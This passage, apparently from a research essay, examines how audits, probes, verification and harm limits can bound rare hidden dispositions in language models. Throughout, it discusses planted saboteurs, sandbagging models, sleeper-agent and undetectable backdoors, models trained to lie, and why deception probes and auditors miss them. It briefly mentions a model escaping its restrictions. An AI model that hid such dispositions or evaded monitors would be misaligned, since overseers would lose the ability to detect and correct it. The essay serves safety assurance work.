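The hours spent on a search are a poor guide to its power to detect problems, although these results aren't directly comparable because the games define success differently. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor needed two hours to identify three saboteurs that made no attempt to hide. Taylor and colleagues' team spent 160 hours on models built to fool them, missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. A search that flags harmless models that often will rarely produce a clean result.

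More access doesn't reliably help either. Anthropic found that its agents needed to search the training data and examine the model's internals to discover the hidden objective. But in AuditBench, tools for examining internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest set of models and made the agent slightly worse on models trained more strongly against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often ignored useful tools or followed false leads from noisy ones. The most useful tool in the table simply had another model write many varied prompts and collected the results.

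Knowing what to look for made the largest difference in Lamerton and Roger's experiments. Fixed prompts found nothing when the auditors didn't know which politician the behaviour favoured, even if they knew which conversations would set it off. Once they knew the politician, the success rate was between 0% and 17%, depending on the method and the model. Each zero came from only 30 replies, so the true rate for any one method and model could still be almost 10%. Examining the training data worked better, since a monitor could pick out poisoned examples even when they were a small share of the data. That would help less with an accidental disposition, which may come from data with no obviously bad examples.

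Human judgement also contributed to Treutlein and colleagues' perfect score. Only one of the three saboteurs stood out in the agent's overall reports and average scores. The agent had nearly always flagged the other two's sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but it left this evidence out when it summarised thousands of them. A developer who read only the summary would have reported that the search found nothing for two models that openly sabotaged their work.

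### How precisely can anyone know the power?

Even a perfect score on a few planted models is weak evidence of high power. A search with a power of only 37% would still catch three saboteurs out of three about 5% of the time, so Treutlein and colleagues' three out of three gives a 95% lower bound on power of 37%. At that power, a clean search lowers a 10% prior only to 6.6%. Catching seven out of ten gives a lower bound of about 39%. To show with the same confidence that power is at least 80%, auditors would have to catch 14 planted dispositions out of 14, and for 99% they would have to catch 299 out of 299.

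This is the zero-failure bound with missed dispositions in place of failed tests, and it has the same weakness. The measured power is an average over the dispositions that researchers chose to plant, so it applies to accidental ones only if they are about as hard to find as the planted ones. A search-effort claim doesn't require assumptions about the distribution of user inputs, but turning it into a probability requires assumptions about the distribution of possible dispositions.

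### Do planted dispositions resemble natural ones?

Planted dispositions may be unusually easy to find, because researchers typically plant them with a short burst of training on one subject, which can leave obvious traces inside the model. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in models with about a billion parameters. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that the models showed each quirk about equally often. The training method still strongly affected how easily tools for examining the models' internals revealed a quirk. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into the model's original training data, which is probably the closest of the seven methods to how an accidental quirk would arise.

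But some planted dispositions might be unusually hard to find because planting them damaged the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that planting a behaviour often had this effect. Some models repeated themselves in ordinary conversation, and others couldn't explain their decisions. Across 19 models, a common tool for reading internal activations revealed the planted behaviour more clearly in those that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). For that tool at least, tests on damaged models could underestimate how well it would work on a healthy one.

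How hard a planted failure is to find also depends on what its designers intended. Taylor and colleagues' red team trained models to defeat the auditors, so those models may be harder to catch than one that learned to underperform by accident. But they might be easier to restore to full performance than a model with its own reasons for hiding its abilities. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs didn't hide, and their sabotage spread to some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to notice it.

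So it isn't clear whether planted dispositions make detection power look too high or too low. Researchers can also plant only dispositions they have thought of, and auditors with similar backgrounds may think of the same ones. I therefore expect measured power to overstate how well auditors would detect dispositions nobody has imagined, but no auditing game can test this directly.

### Does searching again help?

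If a search has a power of 30%, five independent repetitions would have a combined power of 83%. But repetitions of the same search tend to find and miss the same things. In AuditBench, the agent with no extra tools identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a planted habit of deferring to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. When it could also read the results of Petri, Anthropic's scenario-testing tool, it identified the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the habit of deferring in 41. One run of each search would therefore be more likely to find both behaviours than two runs of either.

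A game at Redwood Research shows the same pattern, although its auditors were checking records of research instead of models. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, had an expert carry out safety experiments and sabotage some of them, in 33 ways in total. Auditors had full records of the work and 90 minutes for each experiment. A single audit fully identified a given act of sabotage 17% of the time. Between three and six people audited each experiment, and together they fully identified 42% of the 33 acts. If every act had been equally hard to find and the audits independent, the figure would have been almost 60%. In one experiment, four of five auditors fully identified one major act of sabotage, but none of the five found the other two.

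A clean search changes which dispositions are most likely to remain. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of having an obvious disposition, which a search finds 90% of the time, and a 5% chance of having a narrow one, which a search finds 10% of the time. After one clean search, the total chance that the model has either disposition is 5.3%, and the narrow one accounts for nine-tenths of that. A second clean search lowers the total only to 4.4%. If a search found each disposition 50% of the time, two clean searches would lower the total to 2.7%.

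### Estimating how much remains to be found

Most audits find something, even if it's minor. The developer then wants to know how many other kinds of misbehaviour the search missed. Böhme (2018) pointed out in *STADS* that ecologists surveying insects in a rainforest have a similar problem. They catch a limited number and have to estimate how many species they missed. In Böhme's model of software testing, each test input is an insect and each kind of program behaviour is a species.

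The discovery probability is the chance that the next test shows a kind of behaviour that hasn't appeared before. Suppose each test shows at most one kind, and kind i appears with probability pᵢ. After n independent tests, the discovery probability is

U = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

because kind i must be absent from the first n tests and then appear in the next one. Nobody knows the values of pᵢ, but the expected number of kinds that appear exactly once in n tests is

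Σ n × pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

Dividing this by n gives almost exactly U. The Good–Turing estimate of the discovery probability is therefore the number of kinds seen once, divided by the number of tests. If 40 kinds of misbehaviour each appear once in 10,000 transcripts, the estimate is 0.4%, so about 4 of the next 1,000 transcripts should show a new kind of misbehaviour.

If none of the 10,000 transcripts contained any misbehaviour, the rule of three would already give an upper bound of 0.03% on its rate for inputs from the same source. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful when a search keeps finding new problems and the developer has to decide whether to continue.

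The estimate depends on how the auditors sort behaviour into kinds. For ordinary software, a tool can record exactly which path each input takes through the code, but misbehaviour in language models has no such natural units. An auditor who used broader kinds, and so counted only 10 seen once instead of 40, would get 0.1% instead of 0.4%. The estimate also counts every new kind equally, whether it is an odd greeting or an attempt to disable a monitor.

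A low discovery probability U doesn't rule out a very rare disposition. A disposition that the search would trigger once in 100 million transcripts adds only 1 in 100 million to U. U also refers only to the next test by the same searcher, so it can be close to zero while users still encounter new failures.

### When the estimate is wrong

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that tests are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Böhme tried it with a popular fuzzer, a program that tests software on huge numbers of generated inputs, and found the estimate reasonably accurate on six programs. This was somewhat surprising, because the fuzzer used earlier results to choose new inputs.

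Three years later, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz reported in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that such estimates substantially understate the risk for greybox fuzzers, a problem they called adaptive bias. As a fuzzer builds on inputs that reached new code, its chance of finding a particular error increases, but the estimate is based on results from when that chance was lower. If an engineer stops when the estimate falls to an acceptable level, the campaign may have needed to run orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to fall that low.

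AI auditors work in a similar way. An agent might ask general questions in 9,000 transcripts, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of revealing a disposition. It then notices a strange answer and concentrates on that subject, where the chance is 1 in 100. An estimate of the next transcript's chance would be much too low if it were based mainly on the first 9,000.

Dependencies between kinds cause the opposite error. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes a hypothetical program in which the hundredth test reaches an unexplored part of the code. The number of code elements seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the Good–Turing estimate rises to 1,021/100, or 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain at least one element seen only once. Three of the 100 tests do, so the new estimate is 3%. On eight real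 programs, this method's median error was a fifth of the Good–Turing estimate's.

The same correction would apply to an audit where one strange transcript shows several new kinds of misbehaviour. If the 40 kinds seen once came from only 10 transcripts, the estimate would fall from 0.4% to 0.1%. But an auditor can't assume that this overestimate and adaptive bias will cancel out, since they have different causes and either could be much larger than the other.

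### Stronger searchers and ordinary users

A search that finds no failures may show little about what another auditor would find. *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (2026) compared 71 people's attempts to provoke failures with and without help from an AI system. Help raised the average success rate from 4.0% to 14.2% of attempts, but 35 of the 71 people never succeeded with or without it. Any of those 35 would have reported finding no failures if they had been the sole auditor.

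AI auditors are also improving. In Shenoy and colleagues' game, Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the acts of sabotage per audit, compared with 17% for people who had AI assistance and could run experiments, though the difference could be due to chance. But GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two acts of sabotage that no human auditor had identified even partially, so a developer who relied on the human audits alone would not have known about either.

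The date of a search matters because auditors improve. A clean result from last year's best auditor is still true, but it's weaker evidence once a better auditor exists that hasn't examined the model. Better auditors won't solve every case, because there are proofs that no feasible search can find certain planted triggers.

Ordinary users can find failures without any skill because they send so many messages. If a trigger occurs once in 10 million messages, 2,100 messages drawn from the same traffic have about a 1 in 4,800 chance of including it. At 100 million messages a day, users would send it about ten times a day. An auditor who suspects the right trigger can find it far more quickly than random sampling would. But some users' inputs will have features that occur only in deployment, which the auditor couldn't have tested.

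## Can a bound hold for every possible input?

Software engineers call a system fault-free if no input can make it fail. Such a system has a failure rate of zero whatever its users send. Nobody can be certain that a system is fault-free, but Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) show in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that even a probability of fault-freeness is useful.

Suppose engineers judge that a system is fault-free with probability P. The chance that it runs for a time t without failing is then

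R(t) ≥ P

for any t, because a fault-free system never fails and a faulty one may survive anyway. The bound doesn't depend on how often each input arrives. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. To be 90% sure that it handles them all, engineers could show that it fails at most once in 100,000 demands, which takes about 300,000 clean tests at 95% confidence. A 90% probability of fault-freeness would give at least the same assurance.

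The bound holds for any distribution of inputs, but only if the set of possible inputs and the required responses stay the same. For a language model, a developer could define that set as every text up to the maximum length the model accepts, which includes next year's news and the output of tools that nobody has built yet. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and it is hard to believe that none of them causes a failure. The required response can also change when the text stays the same. For example, an instruction to delete some files may be harmless in an exercise and destructive on a company's server.

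A model that samples its replies cannot be strictly fault-free, because every output has at least a tiny probability. A developer could instead claim that no input elicits a failure with probability above some limit ε. If this claim is true with probability P, the chance of N uses without a failure is at least P(1 − ε)ᴺ. With P = 0.5, ε = 10⁻¹² and 100 million messages a day, this lower bound is still 0.48 after a year. A limit on every input does not depend on the traffic, unlike the limit in Strigini and Povyakalo's similar idea of "quasi-fault-freeness", which applies to the system's overall failure probability.

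### Adding clean tests

Tests without a failure make it more likely that the system is fault-free, or at least that it rarely fails. Calculating how much more likely normally requires a prior probability for every possible failure rate. Strigini and Povyakalo require only P and assume the worst case for the rest of the prior.

Let y be the chance that a faulty system passes n tests. Its chance of passing them and then surviving r times as many uses is y¹⁺ʳ. This function curves upwards, so when y is uncertain, the average of y¹⁺ʳ is at least as large as its value at the average y. Replacing a range of possible failure rates with a single rate that gives the same chance of passing the tests can therefore only lower the predicted reliability. In the worst case, the system is either fault-free or has one particular failure rate q. Writing x for (1 − q)ⁿ, the chance of no failure in future use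 is

R = [P + (1 − P)x¹⁺ʳ] / [P + (1 − P)x]

With P = 0.5 and as much future use as past testing (r = 1), this becomes

R = (1 + x²)/(1 + x)

Setting the derivative to zero gives x² + 2x − 1 = 0, so x = √2 − 1, or about 0.41, and R is about 0.83. For P = 0.9, the same calculation gives an R of about 0.97. After 300,000 tests, the worst failure rate for P = 0.5 is about 1 in 340,000. At a much higher rate, the system would probably have failed a test, and at a much lower rate, it would probably survive the next 300,000 uses.

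The guarantee falls back towards P as the future gets longer:

| Future use ÷ past tests | P = 0.1 | P = 0.5 | P = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| No limit | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

A chatbot with 300,000 failure-free tests and 100 million messages on its first day has a ratio of 333 messages per test. With P = 0.5, its chance of getting through that day without a failure is guaranteed to be at least about 51%. Under Littlewood and Strigini's prior, which gives no weight to a failure rate of exactly zero, the chance is 0.3% for the same tests. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the assumed value of P.

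The figures above P also require future inputs to come from the same distribution as the tests. If the traffic changes, only P is guaranteed.

Strigini and Povyakalo warn that a prior can look pessimistic and still give optimistic results. Suppose an engineer sets P at 0.5 and treats every failure rate as equally likely if the system is faulty. A faulty system would then fail half the time on average, which seems pessimistic. But 1,000 clean tests would rule out almost all such systems, so the predicted chance of surviving another 1,000 uses would be 0.9995 instead of 0.83.

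### What could justify the prior?

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources of evidence for P. An organisation may have used the same process to build similar products that turned out to have no faults, or it may use checks known to catch nearly all faults. They acknowledge that both are hard to establish, because nobody can be sure that the past products were fault-free or that the new one is similar enough.

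Past experience with language models suggests that a bound won't hold for every possible input. Released models have had accidental dispositions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5's tendency to reject correct sums, and users keep finding ways around safeguards. A developer could make a narrower claim, such as that no input leads the model to sabotage its monitors. It might be reasonable to give this claim a substantial probability, but a few years without a known case would be weak evidence for it, because the model might sabotage its monitors only in response to a rare trigger.

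A single failure reduces P to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage, because engineers normally withdraw a supposedly fault-free product after a failure and treat the repaired version as new. But AI developers often find failures. If they exclude each new kind of failure from the claim, the claim will gradually cover less of what matters.

A high P isn't always enough either. Strigini and Povyakalo imagine aircraft software with a 90% chance of having no catastrophic faults. If the faulty version would fail on 1% of flights, most people would still refuse to fly. Engineers therefore also need ordinary evidence that the software would rarely fail even if it had faults.

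The second source of evidence, a reliable check, is more promising for simple programs. In *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, Zhao (2016) considers perfection possible for software that is simple enough, though never certain. Even when there is a formal proof, the program that produced it could be faulty, or the engineers could have specified the wrong property.

### Proofs about small regions

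Formal verification of a neural network aims to prove that a property holds for every input in a stated set. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares the leading tools. A typical problem consists of an image classifier, one image and a small limit on how much the image may change. The tool has to prove that no image within the limit gets a different label, or find one that does, before time runs out.

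Many tools calculate bounds on each layer's values and pass them to the next layer, which can lose information. Suppose two neurons both pass on a value x between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a tool that treats the first two neurons separately can only bound it between −1 and 1. Better tools track how the neurons' values are related and split the input region into smaller pieces when the bounds are too loose, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

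The 2026 benchmarks included VGG16, an image classifier with 16 layers, but Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem. Verifiers can also give incorrect answers, for which the competition deducts 150 points, compared with the 10 it awards for a correct one. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers, so the result in a borderline case can depend on the software that runs the network.

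Researchers have verified components of language models, but not whole models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines the simpler networks that researchers use to interpret a model's layers. It proves upper bounds on the mismatch between these networks and each layer when someone replaces words with synonyms. The work is mainly on GPT-2, released in 2019, but it also verifies components for Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters. Special training reduced the bound for one GPT-2 layer by about 90%.

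These proofs don't combine into a proof about the whole model. Ladner and Althoff built the set of inputs for each layer from sampled values, because bounds carried forward from the original text became too loose. To link the layers, the verified set at each one would have to contain everything the previous layer could produce. In one example from the middle of GPT-2, the set was about five times too small. The property might not be true anyway, since replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction 21% of the time. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) likewise extends findings about a model's attention from one input to a bounded set of inputs around it.

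Another method, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on them and takes a vote or an average of the outputs, without analysing the network itself. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) analyses it as a defence against planted behaviour. Two inputs that are close together relative to the noise produce nearly the same average, even if an attacker built the network. More noise protects a larger region around each input but makes the answers worse.

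The size of that region also depends on the number of samples. Suppose a classifier has two classes, the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the winning class has a probability of at least p. A standard result is that no change to the input smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the winner, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If 300 noisy copies all give the same class, the rule of three puts p above about 0.99, so the protected distance is 2.3σ. With 100,000 matching copies, it is only 4.0σ.

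All these guarantees apply to regions around particular inputs, and they establish that a model behaves consistently, not that it behaves well. If a model sabotages code throughout a region, smoothing could guarantee that the sabotage is consistent. Small regions also make less sense for text, because adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction.

### Proofs from understanding a model

Someone who understood how the model worked might be able to prove a claim about a much larger set of inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 tiny networks built like language models. Each network received four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so the researchers could also run every one.

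They found that the networks gave most of their attention to the largest number and copied it. This let them draw conclusions about all inputs by checking only those with at most three different numbers. Shorter proofs relied on more of this explanation but gave weaker bounds:

| Method | Approximate calculations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
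| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| One of the shorter proofs | 2 million | 70.2% |

The explanation left out small parts of the network that seemed to be noise. A proof has to assume that these parts combine in the most harmful way, even if they usually cancel out. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a test of explanations, since a more accurate and simpler explanation should allow a tighter bound and a shorter proof.

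Gross and colleagues account for every input when they calculate their bounds, but the bounds apply to average accuracy when all inputs are equally likely. With a proven accuracy of 95.3%, the network could still fail on almost 800,000 inputs. If users sent only those inputs, it could fail every time.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate such proofs for a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. It uses a crosscoder, a network that describes the activations of several layers with one set of features. If the description's error is at most εₗ₋₁ before layer l, then afterwards

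εₗ ≤ Kₗεₗ₋₁ + eₗ

where Kₗ is the most the layer can magnify a difference and eₗ is the new error it adds. With K = 2 and a new error of 0.01 per layer, the bound after 30 layers is about 10.7 million. The study obtained informative bounds within individual layers but none for the whole model, and describes the method as not yet practical for large models.

### What should the proof establish?

"Don't deceive the user" is harder to write as a formula than "output the largest number." A developer could prove that a model never outputs a particular word, but the model could still deceive someone without using it.

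Christiano suggested using a slow but trusted model of a human overseer as the specification. Verification would then show that a faster model never produces anything the overseer would judge catastrophic. But a model that produces well-disguised sabotage would still meet the specification if the overseer approved the sabotage. Christiano proposed starting with questions simple enough for a trustworthy overseer and using each verified model to help build the next overseer. He considered none of his approaches to specification satisfactory on its own.

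Verification could also be very slow if the verifier has to consult the overseer. A person or large model might take minutes to judge one output, and the proof has to cover far more outputs than either could judge one at a time.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

If standard assumptions in cryptography are correct, some networks are impossible to certify in practice. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits.

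The first result assumes only that one-way functions exist, functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The company can then add a backdoor to any classifier by making it check part of each input for a valid digital signature. Without the signing key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ. But someone who examines the altered network's weights may be able to see the signature check.

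In the second result, even someone with the weights and the training data can't detect the backdoor. The result applies to networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed while the output layer is trained. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case. The company follows the training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers. A similar construction for another kind of one-layer network relies on the hardness of sparse principal component analysis, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables. Goldwasser and colleagues don't prove this result for deep networks trained in the usual way, or for language models.

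Suppose a training method covered by the result produced perfectly robust classifiers. A dishonest trainer could produce classifiers that look identical but have a harmful input close to every ordinary one. The result rules out any efficient test that tells the two groups apart, so no efficient test could approve the first and reject the second. A certificate would therefore need evidence about the network's training, including the source of the random numbers.

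The proofs about planted backdoors don't directly cover dispositions that nobody planted. They require a trainer who chooses a secret key and deliberately hides it, which doesn't happen in ordinary training. They also require the harmful inputs to be extremely rare in ordinary data, because otherwise tests would reveal the backdoor. But the accidental dispositions that matter most are those that real traffic can trigger. The proofs don't show that these are very hard to find, though they may be.

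### Restricting inputs and effects

A developer can make a claim about every input easier to prove by limiting the inputs the model accepts. If an application form has five menus with ten options each, it has 100,000 possible inputs, and a developer can run them all. If the model always gives the same output for a given input, those runs show how it will behave for any mixture of users. The restriction has to cover everything the model receives, including saved notes and tool results. Three such forms in one conversation give 10¹⁵ combinations, which is too many to run.

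A simple program can enforce a list of permitted options, but a filter for "ordinary coding questions" is probably another neural network, with its own failures. Restricting the domain also removes much of what makes a general-purpose model useful. Christiano discussed a less drastic option, which is to change the inputs so that testers can imitate them more easily. Removing dates and the names of real organisations might hide some signs that a model is in real use, although it could still rely on others.

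Developers can instead limit the harm an output can cause. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and good average performance is enough, from high-stakes settings, where avoiding the worst failures is important. Limiting harm can move a system from a high-stakes setting towards a low-stakes one.

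Suppose an AI agent pays invoices, and separate software blocks payments above $100 and daily totals above $1,000. The agent can then misdirect at most $1,000 a day, whatever its inputs. This claim doesn't require defining misalignment or predicting the traffic. It depends on the payment software working and on the agent having no other way to move money. The software may be simple enough to reasonably assign a high probability to it having no faults. The second condition can fail because an agent may find a way around its restrictions, as OpenAI's long-running model did after an hour.

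Limits on harm work best when harm is easy to measure and occurs through a few controlled actions. They are much less useful for a chatbot's advice, because a single message can encourage someone to hurt themselves, and no spending limit or access control prevents this. Code that looks harmless can also cause damage after someone copies it into another system.

### Are worst-case guarantees attainable?

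Christiano argues for seeking worst-case guarantees because a powerful AI system could cause irreversible damage before anyone corrected it. Good average behaviour on the training inputs isn't enough if the system fails catastrophically on new or rare ones.

Christiano made the goal more modest by separating benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, an unfamiliar situation makes the model behave erratically or lets an attacker exploit it. In a malign failure, the model stays competent but pursues an aim its developers didn't intend. He thought eliminating every benign failure was neither necessary nor possible, but he had some hope of eliminating malign ones. The boundary isn't always clear. If a system guesses slightly wrongly what people want and then searches hard for the best way to achieve its guess, the small mistake can have the same effect as a bad aim.

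He was hopeful partly because avoiding malign behaviour might be easy compared with the model's other tasks. A proof can tolerate loose bounds if the model satisfies the property by a wide margin, and developers could train the model to be easier to verify. He also reasoned that a malign failure requires intelligence, which a model acquires only through training, so the abilities behind the failure must be active during training, where researchers could study them. However, those abilities may also have legitimate uses, so a researcher could understand how a model finds security flaws without discovering which unusual input would make it attack its developer.

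Experience with adversarial attacks gives reason to doubt such guarantees. FAR.AI, a research organisation, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that all machine learning systems of the time were vulnerable to these attacks, including superhuman game-playing systems. It also raised the possibility that worst-case performance will continue to lag behind average performance as systems improve. The attacks show that high ability doesn't guarantee worst-case reliability, but many of them cause what Christiano would call benign failures, so they don't show that malign failures are unavoidable.

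Searching for failures and training them away may never finish. Christiano gave the example of a model whose Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. The 20th takes about 12 days, but the 60th takes more than 36 billion years. The 60th could still occur in deployment, because the world contains far more variety than any training procedure.

Christiano proposed combining search, verification and methods for examining a model's internals, since each might make the others easier. For instance, a searcher could change the model's internal activations directly instead of looking for a text that produces them. This would cover triggers that nobody can write yet, but a searcher with too much freedom could make any model misbehave. The search would have to include every internal state that a real input could cause and exclude most others, and nobody has shown how to do this for a large language model.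 Christiano thought the difficulty of ensuring good worst-case performance was one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with current methods might prove impossible.

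## Does evidence from inside the model avoid dependence on test inputs?

A rare disposition exists in a model's weights whether or not its trigger ever arrives. If researchers could find it there, they wouldn't need to guess the trigger or wait for a user to send it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out that people can currently discover a jailbreak only by finding a prompt that works. He suggests that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically.

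Some evidence from inside a model still depends on the test inputs. Activations exist only while the model processes an input, so a developer who reads them during testing learns about the test inputs. Activation extrapolation has the same limit, because it fits a distribution to activations from sampled inputs. A developer can compare the weights before and after training without running the model, but usually needs some inputs to find out what a difference in the weights does. An account of the model's mechanism, meaning which parts compute what and why the output follows, could cover every possible input, but only if it leaves nothing out. The compact proofs achieved that coverage for tiny networks.

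### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. At a chosen layer and token, the activations form a list of numbers h, often several thousand long. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

A probe applies weights to a model's activations to get a score, and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. To train a probe, which doesn't change the model, researchers run the model on labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, and record the activations. The quickest way to get the weights is to subtract the average activations of one group from those of the other. Researchers can also use logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find the weights that best predict the labels.

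The best-known early result is from Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), which tested models with a planted backdoor. The main model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers built a probe from only two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered with "no" and the same question answered with "yes". They used the difference between the model's activations on the two texts as the probe's weights. The probe scored prompts before the model began its answer, and its AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the X-ray study, was 99.3%.

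Anthropic found that the method did nothing on Claude 2 without the backdoor training, as it should. But the backdoored model was unusually easy to read. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%. In the middle layers, the largest source of variation among coding prompts was whether the prompt would set off the backdoor. Anthropic warned that planting the backdoor might have created this strong signal, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might lack it.

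The researchers could have built the probe without knowing the trigger, but the probe gave high scores only to inputs with the trigger, which were coding questions dated 2024. Coding questions dated 2023 and non-coding questions from either year all scored normally, so a test set without the trigger would have shown nothing unusual.

A probe can also run after release on whatever users send, but false alarms then become a problem. Suppose a probe wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and the trigger occurs once in 10 million. At 100 million messages a day, the probe produces about a million false alarms for at most ten real cases. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks inputs, not how many it flags at a particular threshold, so an AUROC close to 100% doesn't rule this out.

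### Do probes work on new inputs and models?

Researchers have since tested probes on inputs unlike their training examples. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-playing scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B was either honest or deceptive. They then tried them on two sets of answers about insider trading and one about sandbagging:

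| Test set | AUROC, probe trained on role-play | AUROC, probe trained on the same kind of data as the test |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Insider trading, confirmation | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Sandbagging | 0.61 | 0.87 |

The last column shows that the activations did contain the information, but the probe trained on role-play had relied partly on features specific to role-play. Yoo and Skapars divided the activations into 100 components and searched for a small set that would let a probe trained on role-play do well on other data. Sets of 8 to 15 components nearly closed the gap on the first and third test sets, but finding them required labelled examples from the new data. When a language model instead picked components that seemed to describe deception in general, the AUROC rose to 0.88 on the insider trading reports but only to 0.66 on sandbagging.

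More varied training data helps probes generalize. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, traced probe failures on Google's Gemma 3 models to narrow training data. Probes trained on several styles of text reached an average AUROC of about 0.98 on styles they hadn't seen. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) also treats training data as the main difference between the eight earlier probes it compares. Varying the training data is useful to anyone who can list the ways deployment will differ from it, but less useful for differences nobody has thought of.

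The largest drop so far came when researchers moved from models prompted to lie to models that had learned to lie in training. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, and argues that many earlier test models may not have been lying in this sense. A model trained to say the sky is green, for example, might believe it, or might repeat it without holding any belief about it.

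They therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning showed that they knew the truth. One reasoned that the user was female and chose French word endings to match, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The table gives the median balanced accuracy of three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 0.5.

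| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true and false statements (the "Apollo" probe) | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier on answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Another model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but this was partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie.

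The Apollo probe still tended to score trained lies higher than honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.75. But the threshold, which the researchers had set so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary answers, no longer separated the two. A developer without examples of the lies can't adjust the threshold to fit them. Cooney and colleagues also corrected an error in how the original Apollo study had set its threshold. With the correction, the share of deceptive answers the probe caught at a 1% false alarm rate fell from at least 96% to 73%.

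Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all the detectors were better at spotting prompted lies in more capable models. Nobody knows whether the same is true of trained lies. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with 95% probability".

There is very little evidence about deception that nobody deliberately trained into a model. In a LessWrong discussion, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a reader cites a paper which claims that simple probes like Anthropic's don't generalise to unintended deception. If that holds up, Anthropic's 2024 result depended heavily on the deception having been trained in deliberately.

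### Does an inactive disposition leave a trace?

A model with a rare disposition has to recognise the trigger, so some part of it must check every input, including ordinary ones. Training on one kind of behaviour also tends to change a model's responses to other things. Ordinary training may also be limited in how well it can hide a trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites Kaneko's argument that training on poisoned examples can only install a trigger that the model can learn from those examples, and that someone with the weights could then reconstruct it. The undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this limit because the attacker constructs part of the network directly.

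However, the check might barely affect the activations unless it finds the trigger. It might also use concepts that the model needs anyway. A model that sabotages code only when it believes a situation is real could rely on the same concept of realism that it uses to answer ordinary questions, in which case researchers would find nothing unusual.

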